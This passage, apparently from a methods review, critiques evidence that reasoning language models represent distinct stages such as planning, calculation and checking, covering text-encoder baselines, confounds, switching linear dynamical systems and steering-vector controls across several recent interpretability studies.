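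Word counts ignore word order and everything before the span. For example, "84 × 2.4 = 201.6, which is less than 210" is a check only because the model has already proposed 2.4 hours. The hidden state can reflect that proposal, which the span's word counts leave out. The hidden states' lead over word counts therefore shows that the model has combined the words with their context in a form that a linear classifier can use. This is a modest result, because any competent text encoder (a network that turns text into vectors) does something similar.

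The fairer baseline for a hidden-state classifier is a strong text encoder given the same text up to the same token, the same labelled examples and the same kind of classifier. In a related task, *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) compares how well GPT-4.1 and BERT, an older and much smaller text encoder, label Schoenfeld's episodes, such as planning and verifying, without using the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace.

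In some studies, the text classifier is given less text than the model had processed when the hidden state was recorded. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when models decide to act or abstain, found that classifiers on hidden states were only modestly better than a TF-IDF classifier before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. The TF-IDF classifier was given only the prompt in both cases, so some of the later gap may come from information in the reasoning text.

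*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has a similar problem. Hidden states from the first step of a trace predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than TF-IDF on the text of that step. The paper treats this gap as evidence that the hidden states contain information the text lacks. But the hidden states also reflect the question, and its difficulty helps predict whether the model will answer correctly. A stronger text classifier might also find signs of a mistake in the first step that TF-IDF misses.

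### Text encoders as rivals

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests into eight classes, using three yes-or-no labels for whether answering requires outside information, processing of that information, and a change to an external system. They trained classifiers on hidden states from four models at the end of the prompt, and on three representations of the same text: word counts, word and character sequences, and vectors from a text encoder called E5.

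| Percentage of requests with all three labels right | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Word and character sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 text encoder | 84.1 | 37.3 |
| Hidden states, range over four models | 92.5–94.8 | 58.2–62.3 |

One misleading request stated that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables and then asked how many cables it listed. The title suggests a need to look up live data, but the answer is in the request. Unlike Jeong and colleagues, Choo and colleagues also tested the text baselines on these misleading examples. All of them did much worse than on ordinary requests, which confirms that the wording was hard for surface methods. The hidden-state classifiers still led by about 20 points, but their own scores fell by more than 30 points, so they had relied partly on surface cues.

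This lead does not show that the text lacks the information, because a strong language model can recover the labels from the text. Choo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the misleading requests independently from the text, and kept only those that passed its checks. E5 is also a small network by current standards, and a larger encoder might close much of the gap. The study concerns requests rather than steps of a trace, so its design can be applied to reasoning stages but its numbers can't.

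Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared hidden-state classifiers with text-based methods in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They labelled each reasoning step important or removable by how much it influenced later steps and whether the model could still reach the right answer without it, rather than by reading the text. The hidden-state classifiers were at least 80% accurate on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. TF-IDF, sentence vectors and ModernBERT, a fine-tuned text encoder, all did worse, even when ModernBERT was given the preceding context. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored at most 60% when asked to judge the steps directly, but it had no labelled examples.

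Nikankin and colleagues also gave each step to the model without the earlier text. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, so context accounts for much of the advantage. A classifier that used position, length, the share of numbers and other surface features did better than guessing but much worse than one that used the hidden states.

In their most informative comparison, Nikankin and colleagues gave one model's traces to a second model, recorded the second model's hidden states and trained a classifier on them to predict which steps were important for the first model. Across all pairs of models, this classifier was as accurate as one trained on the first model's own states. The information about importance was therefore available to another capable language model from the written trace, without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. Nikankin and colleagues nevertheless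 take their results as evidence of an abstract concept that may not surface in the text.

The same comparison would be the best available text baseline for reasoning stages. If a second model's hidden states predict planning, calculation and checking just as well, the first model may still represent those stages, but its hidden states provide no information about them beyond what can be obtained from the trace. It would be more interesting if the first model's hidden states predicted the stages better, though the second model might just extract less information from the trace. That explanation would be less likely if the gap persisted across several other models, including stronger ones.

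A study could also use hidden states to predict the stage of the next step, since its label is not yet in the text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for events in 2,000 stories by four models. Hidden states predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the events' overall frequencies did. But they were significantly better than a strong text encoder only for the next event, when the encoder read the story up to the same character. Without this second comparison, the results might have suggested that hidden states held information about much later events that the text did not. In reasoning traces, even an advantage over the encoder for the next step would need careful interpretation at a blank line, because the hidden state there determines the first word of that step.

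### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Researchers can also test the effect of wording by changing it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They studied the entries of sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues used for the RISE plot. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning data set, they selected the 100 entries whose activity differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then found the tokens on which each entry was most active and inserted a few of them into web text.

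Between 45% and 90% of the entries became more active, counting increases as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, between 23% and 66% of the entries rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The counts may still be somewhat high, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result for each entry. They also compared the altered passages with the originals, not with passages containing random inserted words.

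They tested 248 of the entries that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model proposed what each entry detected, then wrote ordinary text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None met the researchers' standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

An entry for planning might reasonably become active when a recipe lays out its steps, but this strict test could count that as a false alarm. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single entries, since information about reasoning could be spread over many. They compared reasoning with other text, not one stage of reasoning with another. Still, the study shows that an entry can distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary text very well while responding mainly to a few words.

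The method would suit a study of stages. In the train problem, a researcher could add "Wait," to the start of step 5, run the edited trace through the model and see whether the score for checking rises. They could also rewrite step 4 as "84 × 2.4 = 201.6, but the distance is 210" and see whether the score stays high. An insertion can change what a step does as well as its wording, so people should relabel the edited steps without knowing which ones changed.

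### Task format and a regression that could not fail

Sahoo and colleagues argue that a perfect separation of three types of reasoning came entirely from task format. They tested Qwen3-14B on 250 problems from each of three data sets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules to reach a necessary conclusion), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (looking for the best explanation). A linear classifier separated the three types with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40, where a UMAP plot also showed three clean clusters. A classifier for the data set necessarily did equally well, because the two sets of labels divide the problems in the same way.

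To remove the effect of format, they used regression to predict each hidden state from its data set, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They then subtracted the prediction and trained a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation is "entirely format-driven".

The regression would have given this result whether or not the model represents types of reasoning. Suppose that, along one direction, the hidden states average +5 for deduction, +1 for induction and −6 for abduction. Because each type comes from one data set, a regression on data set predicts these averages exactly. Subtracting its predictions moves all three averages to 0, whether they reflected format, subject matter or a representation of deduction.

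A linear classifier then has nothing to use. Let *r*ᵢ be what remains of hidden state *i*, and let *y*ᵢ꜀ be 1 if problem *i* belongs to class *c* and 0 otherwise. If the classifier starts with all its weights at zero, it gives each of the three equally common classes a probability of 1/3. The slope of its training loss with respect to the weights for class *c* is

Σᵢ (1/3 − *y*ᵢ꜀) *r*ᵢ

Each class now averages zero, so this sum is zero for every class. Because the loss has no local minima other than its lowest point, zero weights are already the best choice, and the classifier does no better than chance. Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which slightly shrinks its predictions, so a small part of the differences remained, but the result was still close to chance.

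Because there is only one data set for each reasoning type, neither the original 100% nor the fall to 33.5% shows whether the result reflects reasoning type or format. Sahoo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their limitations, noting that regressing out the data set may remove genuine signal.

The paper suggests regressing out only the number of options and the response length. The classifier would then not be certain to fail, but its success would be hard to interpret. It was still nearly perfect on LogiQA and ARC alone, which both have four options, but these data sets differ in vocabulary and subject as well as reasoning type. The reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier given only the number of options also needs checking. Such a classifier can identify every αNLI problem, which has two options, and guess between the other two types, for an accuracy of about 67%.

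A better design would vary the type of reasoning and the data set separately. A researcher could train a classifier to distinguish LogiQA from αNLI, then test whether it can tell FOLIO, another deductive benchmark, from AbductionRules, another abductive one. A classifier that had learned only the peculiarities of the first two data sets should fail. Success would be more convincing if all the problems had the same format, the same number of options and similar vocabulary.

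Sahoo and colleagues offer separate evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three types. They compared each written response with short descriptions of the three types, and the closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they call only marginally above chance. But if all 750 responses counted, that is about five standard errors above the one-third expected by chance, so the responses do differ somewhat between types. The measure is also crude, because it relies on similarity to descriptions the researchers wrote themselves.

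None of this concerns stages directly, because the hidden states came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and the researchers had switched off its thinking mode. But the problem with the regression can also arise in a study of stages. If every restatement of the problem comes in the first tenth of a trace and no other stage does, regressing out that tenth removes everything that distinguishes restatement. A better first step is to count how many steps of each stage occur at each position, length and format. If two stages never share a value for one of these variables, the data cannot separate the stage from the confound, even with regression.

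### Tests for a study of stages

| Confound | Test | Result that would count against a stage reading |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | Predict the stage from position alone, then score the probe within each fifth of the trace | Position does as well as the hidden states, or the probe falls to chance within the fifths |
| Step count | Compare steps of the same stage that have different numbers | The probe's score follows the number, even when the stage stays the same |
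| Cue words | Insert "Wait" into calculations and rewrite checks without their usual phrases | The score for checking follows the words |
| General wording | Train a classifier on word counts and position together | It matches the hidden states |
| Meaning that a reader could find in the text | Give a strong text encoder, or a second language model, the same text up to the same token | It matches the hidden states, which would count against information beyond the text but not against a representation of stages |
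| Digits and symbols | Compare stages among steps with similar shares of both | The probe falls to chance |
| Step length | Predict the stage from length alone, then compare steps of similar length | Length does as well as the hidden states, or the probe falls to chance |
| Task format or data set | Include every stage in every data set, then test on a new data set and format | The probe works only on the data sets used to train it |

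## Distinct clusters or a continuous path

A classifier can recover the stage of every step even if the hidden states form no separate groups. Suppose the states of many steps are spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 3, and we label those below 1 "planning", those between 1 and 2 "calculation" and those above 2 "checking". A classifier with thresholds at 1 and 2 recovers every label. *K*-means with three clusters cuts the line in the same two places, so the adjusted Rand index is 1. The silhouette score is about 0.59. Yet the line has no gaps, and a planning step just below 1 is closer to the calculation step just above it than to most other planning steps.

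If the stages were distinct clusters, few steps would lie between them. A researcher can test this by projecting new steps onto the line between two stages' average hidden states and checking whether fewer land in the middle than near either average. A clear dip in the middle is evidence of two groups, though noise can fill a narrow gap.

Gupta and Kumar point out that much work on the internals of language models assumes that reasoning has discrete phases, which researchers could study or steer one at a time. If the hidden states change gradually instead, the borders between stages are partly the labeller's choice.

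### A hidden regime that chooses the rule

The steps of a trace come in order, so a stage could also differ from others in how the hidden state moves, even if its states overlap with theirs. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) looks for such differences. Let *z*ₜ be the hidden state at step *t*, usually after some reduction in dimensions, and let *s*ₜ be a hidden regime numbered from 1 to *K*. The model assumes that

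*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A*₍*s*ₜ₎ *z*ₜ + *b*₍*s*ₜ₎ + noise

where each regime has its own matrix *A*, vector *b* and noise covariance. The current regime therefore chooses which linear rule moves the state to its next value. A table of probabilities *T*ᵢⱼ gives the chance that regime *j* follows regime *i*.

In a one-dimensional example, regime 1 might move the state from *z* to 0.5*z* + 5 and regime 2 might move it to 0.5*z*, each with noise of standard deviation 1. From *z* = 4, regime 1 leads to about 7 and regime 2 to about 2. If the next state is 6.8, that move is almost 100,000 times more likely under regime 1. The state can pass through 4 under either regime, so a plot of positions might mix the two.

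Researchers usually fit the model with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two calculations:

1. Given the current rules, the forward–backward algorithm computes the probability of each regime at each step, using both earlier and later states.
2. Given those probabilities, weighted least squares re-estimates each regime's rule, counting a step more heavily the more likely it is to belong to that regime. The expected number of switches gives the new transition table.

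The fit uses no stage labels, so a match between regimes and stages would be informative. But, like *k*-means, the procedure returns *K* groups from any data. A common way to choose *K* is to minimise the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every extra parameter. Each regime has about 2,460 parameters in 40 dimensions and about 25 million in 4,096, so studies have to reduce the dimensionality of the hidden states first.

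### Four regimes in short traces

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, recorded the final-layer state at the end of each sentence for eight language models. They kept 40 principal components, which held about half the variance. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next state, and a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with four regimes explained 68% on new traces. In a separate comparison within the same 40 dimensions, a model with four regimes explained 74% of the variance and a model with one regime explained 58%.

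None of the eight models was a reasoning model. The data contain about 40,000 moves between sentences in 9,800 traces, or roughly four per trace, which leaves little room for a sequence of stages. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest names for the regimes, such as "systematic decomposition", but do not compare them with stage labels.

Carson and Reisizadeh turned to regimes because the errors of the single linear rule fell into several clusters. If they fitted that rule to several models together, differences between the models could also produce such clusters. Rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on grade-school mathematics explained 73% of the variance for that model but only 48% for Mistral-7B on the same problems. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded small moves, which could create clusters as well. In one dimension, removing the middle of a single bell curve leaves two groups, although the effect would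 be weaker in 40 dimensions.

Some of the 68% may also come from hindsight. The formula for predicting the next state uses regime probabilities based only on states up to the present, but Carson and Reisizadeh computed these probabilities with the forward–backward algorithm, which normally uses later states as well. Hindsight can "explain" much of the variance even in pure noise. If the noise follows a bell curve centered at zero, knowing only whether the next value is above or below zero explains 64% of the variance.

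### Several straight lines or one curve

Even without hindsight, several linear rules can predict better than one when the states follow a single smooth rule throughout. Suppose one number in the next state is the square of a number in the current state, and the current number is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single straight line explains none of the variance, because the falling and rising halves cancel. Two lines, one for each half, explain about 94%, and four explain 99.6%.

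If each trace moved slowly from −1 to 1, the fitted regimes would persist for many steps and always appear in the same order. They could match planning, calculation and checking quite well simply because those stages also tend to come in that order.

A fair test therefore has to compare the switching model with a single nonlinear rule. Carson and Reisizadeh did this in a case study, where they inserted misinformation into conversations with two models and recorded about 50 steps per trace. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) with three regimes explained 69% to 72% of the variance. A recurrent neural network, which can learn a nonlinear rule, explained 46% to 58%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. This is evidence for switching, but the researchers chose the steps at which to insert the misleading prompts. The models' agreement with the false claims also tended to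 jump from near 0 to near 1, and ordinary reasoning may have no such jumps.

### Regimes that follow position and token type

Gupta and Kumar tested the idea by fitting an SLDS to hidden states from layer 16 of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 997 traces on problems from the MATH benchmark. They then compared the regimes with phase labels. The normalised mutual information between regimes and phases was at most 0.005 under all three experimental conditions. With two equally common phases and two equally common regimes, a value of 0.005 would mean a match on about 54% of steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

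The regimes did vary with position in the trace (χ² = 2,343) and token type (χ² = 293). These values are too large to be due to chance, but χ² grows with the amount of data, so they do not show how strong either relationship is.

Gupta and Kumar also found that the hidden states shift slightly at phase boundaries. Along the second principal component, Cohen's *d* was −0.293, meaning the two groups' averages differed by 0.293 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier using this component alone would be right about 56% of the time. The shift is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 8.5 × 10⁻⁶) but far too small to separate the phases on a plot.

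The evidence that PCA directions are unrelated to phase directions is a rank correlation of −0.025. Gupta and Kumar say this lack of relation explains why dimensionality reduction "systematically discards the phase signal". But a correlation near zero suggests a weaker conclusion, that PCA keeps or drops directions regardless of how much phase information they carry.

This complicates their main conclusion, that reasoning is a continuous process. If the SLDS received only the leading principal components, it may have missed phases in the other directions. Even with all the components, an SLDS fits its regimes to predict the next state. If token type affects the next state more than the phase does, the regimes will follow token type, even when the phases are distinct.

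The failure to recover phases therefore shows that, under one set of labels, phases are not the main factor in how these states move at layer 16, but it isn't direct evidence of continuity. Phases could still be distinct at another layer or under another label scheme. The result is also compatible with the high classifier scores that Jeong and colleagues found in other models, because a classifier is trained on the labels to find the features that separate phases.

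### Regimes from a contrastive encoder

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared four reasoning models with the base models from which they were trained, using the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. Instead of PCA, they used CEBRA, a method that trains a small neural network to place related states close together. For a step with encoded state *z*, a related step *z*⁺ and unrelated steps *z*⁻, training minimises

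−log [ exp(*z* · *z*⁺ / τ) / (exp(*z* · *z*⁺ / τ) + Σ exp(*z* · *z*⁻ / τ)) ]

where every encoded state has length 1 and τ is a constant. The related step is a neighbour in the same trace. The unrelated steps come from distant parts of that trace or from other problems.

Harrasse and colleagues then fitted an SLDS to the encoded states and had a language model label each sentence with a stage. Some regimes matched stages well. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work. The model used its regimes fairly evenly on these problems, at least in the last layer, so these shares are probably far above chance.

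The match is weaker for planning, which was spread over several regimes in all three models that Harrasse and colleagues examined this way. Uncertainty and checking shared a regime in the two smaller models but had separate regimes in the 14-billion-parameter one. Stating the final answer had its own regime in every model, but this may reflect position, since answers come last. Harrasse and colleagues do not check whether their regimes follow position alone, as the regimes in Gupta and Kumar's study did.

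The encoder could have created persistent regimes, since it learns to place neighbouring steps together. Harrasse and colleagues therefore retrained it to place random non-adjacent steps from the same trace together instead. The reasoning models still stayed in a regime more often than the base models in all 12 combinations of model and data set. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on GSM8K, the probability of staying fell from 0.82 to 0.76 in the reasoning model and from 0.74 to 0.50 in the base model. Removing the part of the fitting procedure meant to favour persistence made almost no difference.

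This control rules out adjacency as the source of the gap between base and reasoning models. But the encoder still learns to group steps from the same trace, so it can favour features that stay constant within a trace, such as the subject of the problem, and regimes based on subject would also persist.

A second control suggests that something like this is happening. Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the order of the encoded sentences within each trace and refitted the SLDS. For the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, the average run of steps in one regime fell from 7.98 to 3.04. If each trace used five regimes equally often, shuffled runs would average about 1.25 steps. Steps from the same trace therefore share a regime more often than they would under equal use, even after shuffling.

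Shuffling also turned the advantage over a single linear rule into a disadvantage in every case. For the same model, the difference in the share of variance explained fell from +0.061 to −0.349. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning and not only on where the states lie. That seems right, but shuffling would break up a smooth path just as much, so the control cannot distinguish regimes from a path.

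The same is true of another test, in which they randomly reassigned the fitted rules among the regimes and prediction became much worse. Swapping the two lines in the squared-number example would also ruin the prediction, even though nothing switches there.

The gains from switching between regimes are also small. On GSM8K and MATH-500, using several regimes explained 3.5 to 11.6 percentage points more variance than using one linear rule. In all six pairs of models and data sets, the gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model, which doesn't fit well with the claim that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes.

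Longer runs could also come from longer traces. A smooth path that crosses five regions averages two sentences per region if the trace has 10 sentences, and eight if it has 40. On problems that both 14-billion-parameter models solved, Harrasse and colleagues found average runs of 2.86 steps in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model. If the reasoning model wrote about three times as many sentences, a smooth path would produce about the same difference.

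Harrasse and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the regimes of an SLDS can be recovered from data. The proof assumes that a switching system produced the data, so it can't show that one did. They acknowledge this and treat the SLDS as an approximation. Their experiments transplanting the fitted dynamics into base models address the separate question of whether the model uses the regimes.

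### Phases in learned coarse states

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Harrasse and colleagues also tried applying PCA before the SLDS, and this broke the traces into many short-lived regimes. PCA may therefore also be why Gupta and Kumar's regimes matched the phases poorly.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* offers a likely explanation. As described earlier, it found readable phases in compressed states of gpt-oss-20b but not in raw ones. It also compared a small language model's states at occurrences of the word "and" in different scenes of a story. The raw states clustered by the word itself, while the compressed states clustered by scene. If token identity dominates the raw states, an SLDS fitted to them or to their principal components will tend to find token types.

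The compression network learns to make each compressed state predictable from the one before it, which could smooth the data until phases seem to appear. A comparison in the study suggests that smoothing alone does not produce phases that match the reasoning. A sparse autoencoder trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features also produced longer runs than the raw states, but the changes between its runs did not coincide with changes in the reasoning. On one trace, runs averaged 7.3 tokens for the compressed states, 4.6 for this autoencoder, and between 2.2 and 2.6 for the raw states, their principal components and an ordinary autoencoder.

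Even 7.3 tokens is shorter than a typical sentence, so the phases change quickly, but they also recur. In the study's main example, the model interrupts a long stretch of algebra several times to question its work, with phrases such as "Wait, we already added 6", and then returns to the same algebra group. Position in the trace cannot explain these returns, because it only increases.

Even if the phases are readable, they may not be discrete. The study uses a single neural network to model how the compressed state changes, with no hidden regimes. On mathematics problems, a network of this kind explained about 91% of the variance in the next compressed state. The best result using raw states, principal components or ordinary autoencoder features was about 72%. The researchers identified the phases by clustering afterwards, which could have divided a continuous space in the same way.

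### Where the state is and how it changes

Stages may not appear as clusters of positions. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 logical structures, each on 20 topics and in four languages. They ran the arguments through several models and averaged the final-layer states within each step. They then compared the positions of these averages, the changes from one step to the next and the curvature of the path, defined as 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive points.

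For Qwen3 0.6B, the table gives the average similarity between arguments that share a logical structure, a topic or a language. The figures are cosine similarities for positions and changes, and correlations for curvature.

| What is compared | Same logic | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Step-to-step changes | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

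Positions mostly reflect language, while changes and curvature reflect logical structure more than anything else. Five other models showed the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the steps before the model read them, the similarities of positions stayed almost the same, but those of changes and curvature fell to 0.04 or less.

This is a reason to study reasoning stages by how states change as well as where they lie, as an SLDS does. But a similarity of 0.17 is low, and step length may contribute to the curvature result. Rewriting an argument on a new topic tends to keep the same steps short, and averages over short steps scatter more, which bends the path in the same places. Shuffling the steps also destroys that pattern of lengths, so it doesn't rule out this explanation. The models were also reading finished arguments, whose logical structure is different from stages of reasoning.

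Zhou and colleagues call these paths "flows" and assume that the states lie on a smooth curve. A smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the assumption is not evidence of continuity.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured gradual change more directly. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the correct answer from the final-layer state at different points in a trace. The classifiers' accuracy changed steadily during reasoning tasks but stayed fairly stable on a task with little reasoning. Further experiments indicated that most of the change came from the meaning of the generated text rather than from the extra computation.

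Averages over many traces can look gradual even when every trace changes suddenly. If each of 100 traces jumps from 0 to 1 at a different step between 1 and 100, their average rises in a straight line. Researchers therefore need to look for sudden changes within individual traces.

### What would decide it

The two main studies used the same reasoning model, DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, and both included MATH problems. They used different layers, encoders and labels. Gupta and Kumar used layer 16, while Harrasse and colleagues used layers 22 and 31. A direct comparison would apply both label schemes to one set of traces and fit the same SLDS at all three layers, once after PCA and once after the contrastive encoder.

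If the contrastive encoder alone produced regimes that matched the stages at layer 16, PCA would probably explain Gupta and Kumar's result. If both encoders produced matching regimes at layer 22 but not at layer 16, the layer would be the better explanation. The comparison should use the adjusted Rand index and include a baseline that uses only position.

This would settle whether the regimes match the stages, but not whether the stages form distinct clusters or a continuous path. Much of the evidence so far fits both views.

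| Finding | Distinct regimes | One smooth, curved path |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier recovers the stage | Expected | Expected |
| Several linear rules predict better than one | Expected | Expected |
| Shuffling the steps shortens the regimes | Expected | Expected |
| Few states lie between neighbouring stages | Expected if the regimes differ in position | Not expected |
| The state moves unusually far at stage boundaries | Expected if the regimes differ in position | Not expected |
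| Several linear rules beat one flexible nonlinear rule on new problems | Expected if the current state does not reveal the regime | Not expected |

For the last test, the SLDS must infer the current regime from earlier states only, and the nonlinear rule should use the same earlier states. Otherwise, one model could predict better only because it had information from later states or more context.

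Researchers should also run the whole procedure, including the encoder, on artificial traces that drift without any regimes. The random walk with a pull towards its centre, described earlier as a check on PCA, would work. If the procedure finds equally persistent regimes in the artificial traces, persistence in the real traces is not evidence that the model switches between stages.

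## Testing whether the model uses the separation

A probe may detect information that the model does not use, even when wording and position do not explain the probe's success. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model is writing and seeing how the rest of the trace differs.

### Adding a direction or taking it out

A common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one labelled group's average state from another's at the same layer:

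*s* = average state of checks − average state of calculations

During generation, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state at chosen tokens:

*h*′ = *h* + α*s*

If the model uses the direction, a positive α should produce more checks and a negative α fewer. The alternative is to project the direction out. If *w* is *s* divided by its length, then

*h*′ = *h* − α(*w* · *h*)*w*

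With α = 1, this removes the whole component along *w*. With α = −1, it doubles the component.

The two methods can put the model in different states. Suppose the component along *w* averages 7 for checks and 3 for calculations. Adding −*s* moves an average check to 3, where calculations normally are, but it also moves an average calculation to −1. Projection moves both to 0, which may be outside the usual range for either. If the model then writes nonsense, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of information about the stage. A smaller change that still removes the difference is to set the component to 5, midway between the two averages, for every step.

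A difference of averages also includes everything else that differs between the groups. If checks come later in the trace and more often in failed attempts, *s* partly encodes position and failure. An effect of *s* on the model's behaviour doesn't show whether checking, position or failure information caused it.

### What a fair test compares

Adding any large enough vector to the hidden states changes what a model writes, so the researcher needs to compare the effect of *s* with the effects of random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and tokens. The *p*-value comes from the same formula as in a permutation test, with random vectors in place of shuffles, so with 20 random vectors it can't go below 1/21 ≈ 0.048.

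Random vectors are a weak control because they mostly push the state in directions where real states may hardly vary. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction. A stronger control is to shuffle the stage labels within each trace, recalculate the difference of averages and scale it to the length of *s*.

The test also needs to compare steering with a method that acts only on words, such as lowering the scores of "Wait" and "Alternatively" whenever the model picks a token. If both have the same effect, the experiment gives little reason to think the vector represents checking rather than the words that introduce it.

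Finally, the researcher should measure how often each stage occurs and how often the answer is right. A vector can halve the number of checks without affecting accuracy, or raise accuracy by stopping the model from repeating itself. The researcher should not count stages by keyword, because a vector that suppresses the word "Wait" would then appear to suppress checking even if the model still checks its work in other words.

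### Steering against a word penalty

Chen and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of reflection and transition steps from that of execution steps, and added the result to the model's hidden state at every blank line. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, they did this at layer 20 of 28. They compared this method, called steering, to penalizing words typical of reflection and transition. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Greedy" means the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and "sampled" means it picks tokens partly at random.

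| Model and problems | Decoding | Unchanged | Word penalty | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | Greedy | 67.0 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | Sampled | 79.9 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| 7B, programming | Greedy | 44.5 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| 7B, programming | Sampled | 49.7 | 53.8 | 56.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hard MATH-500 problems | Greedy | 86.6 | 83.2 | 85.5 |

In the first row, steering raises accuracy by 11.0 points and the penalty raises it by 9.6. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The penalty also achieves most of the reduction in length, with the average response falling from 4,526 tokens to 3,340, compared with 3,154 for steering.

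Sampling alone raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 12.9 points, more than the 11 points steering added under greedy decoding. With sampling, steering added only 1.7 points. A likely reason is that greedy decoding can trap a small model in a loop, and either steering or a little randomness can break the loop. Chen and colleagues also say that steering prevents endless rechecking. If this explanation is right, much of the 11-point gain came from escaping loops. Steering still shortened the sampled responses by 26%, so its effect on length is more robust than its effect on accuracy.

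The programming results are better evidence that the vector does more than change a few words. With greedy decoding, steering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.2 points, compared with 1.8 for the penalty, even though the vector came from mathematics problems. With sampling, steering beat the penalty in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.4 to 4.0 points. As described earlier, steering also reduced reflections that had been reworded without the penalised words. A penalty on a longer list of openings, applied only after blank lines, would be a stronger comparison.

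On hard problems, steering cut QwQ-32B-Preview's average response from 2,793 tokens to 2,323 but lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points, or about three problems. That difference is too small to show that steering hurts accuracy, but there is no sign that it helps. The model solved most of the problems without steering, so it may have made fewer useless checks for steering to remove.

The direction of the push matters. When Chen and colleagues weakened execution instead, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%. This fall is weaker evidence than a gain would be, because harmful pushes are easy to find and their main comparisons include no random vectors.

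### Steering at the last layer

Zhang and colleagues averaged the dictionary entries specific to reflection to get a direction. They then either strengthened this direction in the hidden state at the end of each step or projected it out. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 90.5 reflection steps per response without either change.

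| Change to the reflection component | Reflection steps |
|---|---|
| Subtracted 1.5 times | 58.6 |
| Subtracted once | 73.6 |
| None | 90.5 |
| Added once | 131.0 |
| Added 1.5 times | 166.9 |

The table follows the paper's worked example, in which subtracting the component reduces the number of reflections from four to two and adding it raises the number to six. The signs in the paper's formula imply the reverse. The same direction also worked on other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, the count was 53.2 without steering, 45.4 with the component subtracted and 62.8 with it added.

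These shifts are large and orderly, but the intervention was at the final layer. Nothing later in the model reads a final-layer state except the calculation that scores the next token. Using the token vectors *u* from the section on choosing activations, and again ignoring some rescaling, the score of a candidate token *t* becomes

*u*(*t*) · *h*′ = *u*(*t*) · *h* − α(*w* · *h*)(*u*(*t*) · *w*)

The last term is a word penalty that lowers the score of every token whose vector points along *w* and raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point the other way. At the end of a step, it can affect only the first token of the next step. The experiment therefore shows that the first token strongly influences whether the model goes on to reflect, but it can't show that any later computation uses a representation of reflection.

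The same applies to a "confidence" direction that Zhang and colleagues found by searching for dictionary entries that make the model more certain of its next token. Applying it at the last layer reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one question out of 30. Cutting visible reflections thus had little apparent effect on the answers, although 30 questions are too few to rule out a moderate loss. Repeating the experiment at a middle layer and comparing the direction with a penalty on opening words would better test whether it does anything the penalty doesn't.

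### When random pushes also correct answers

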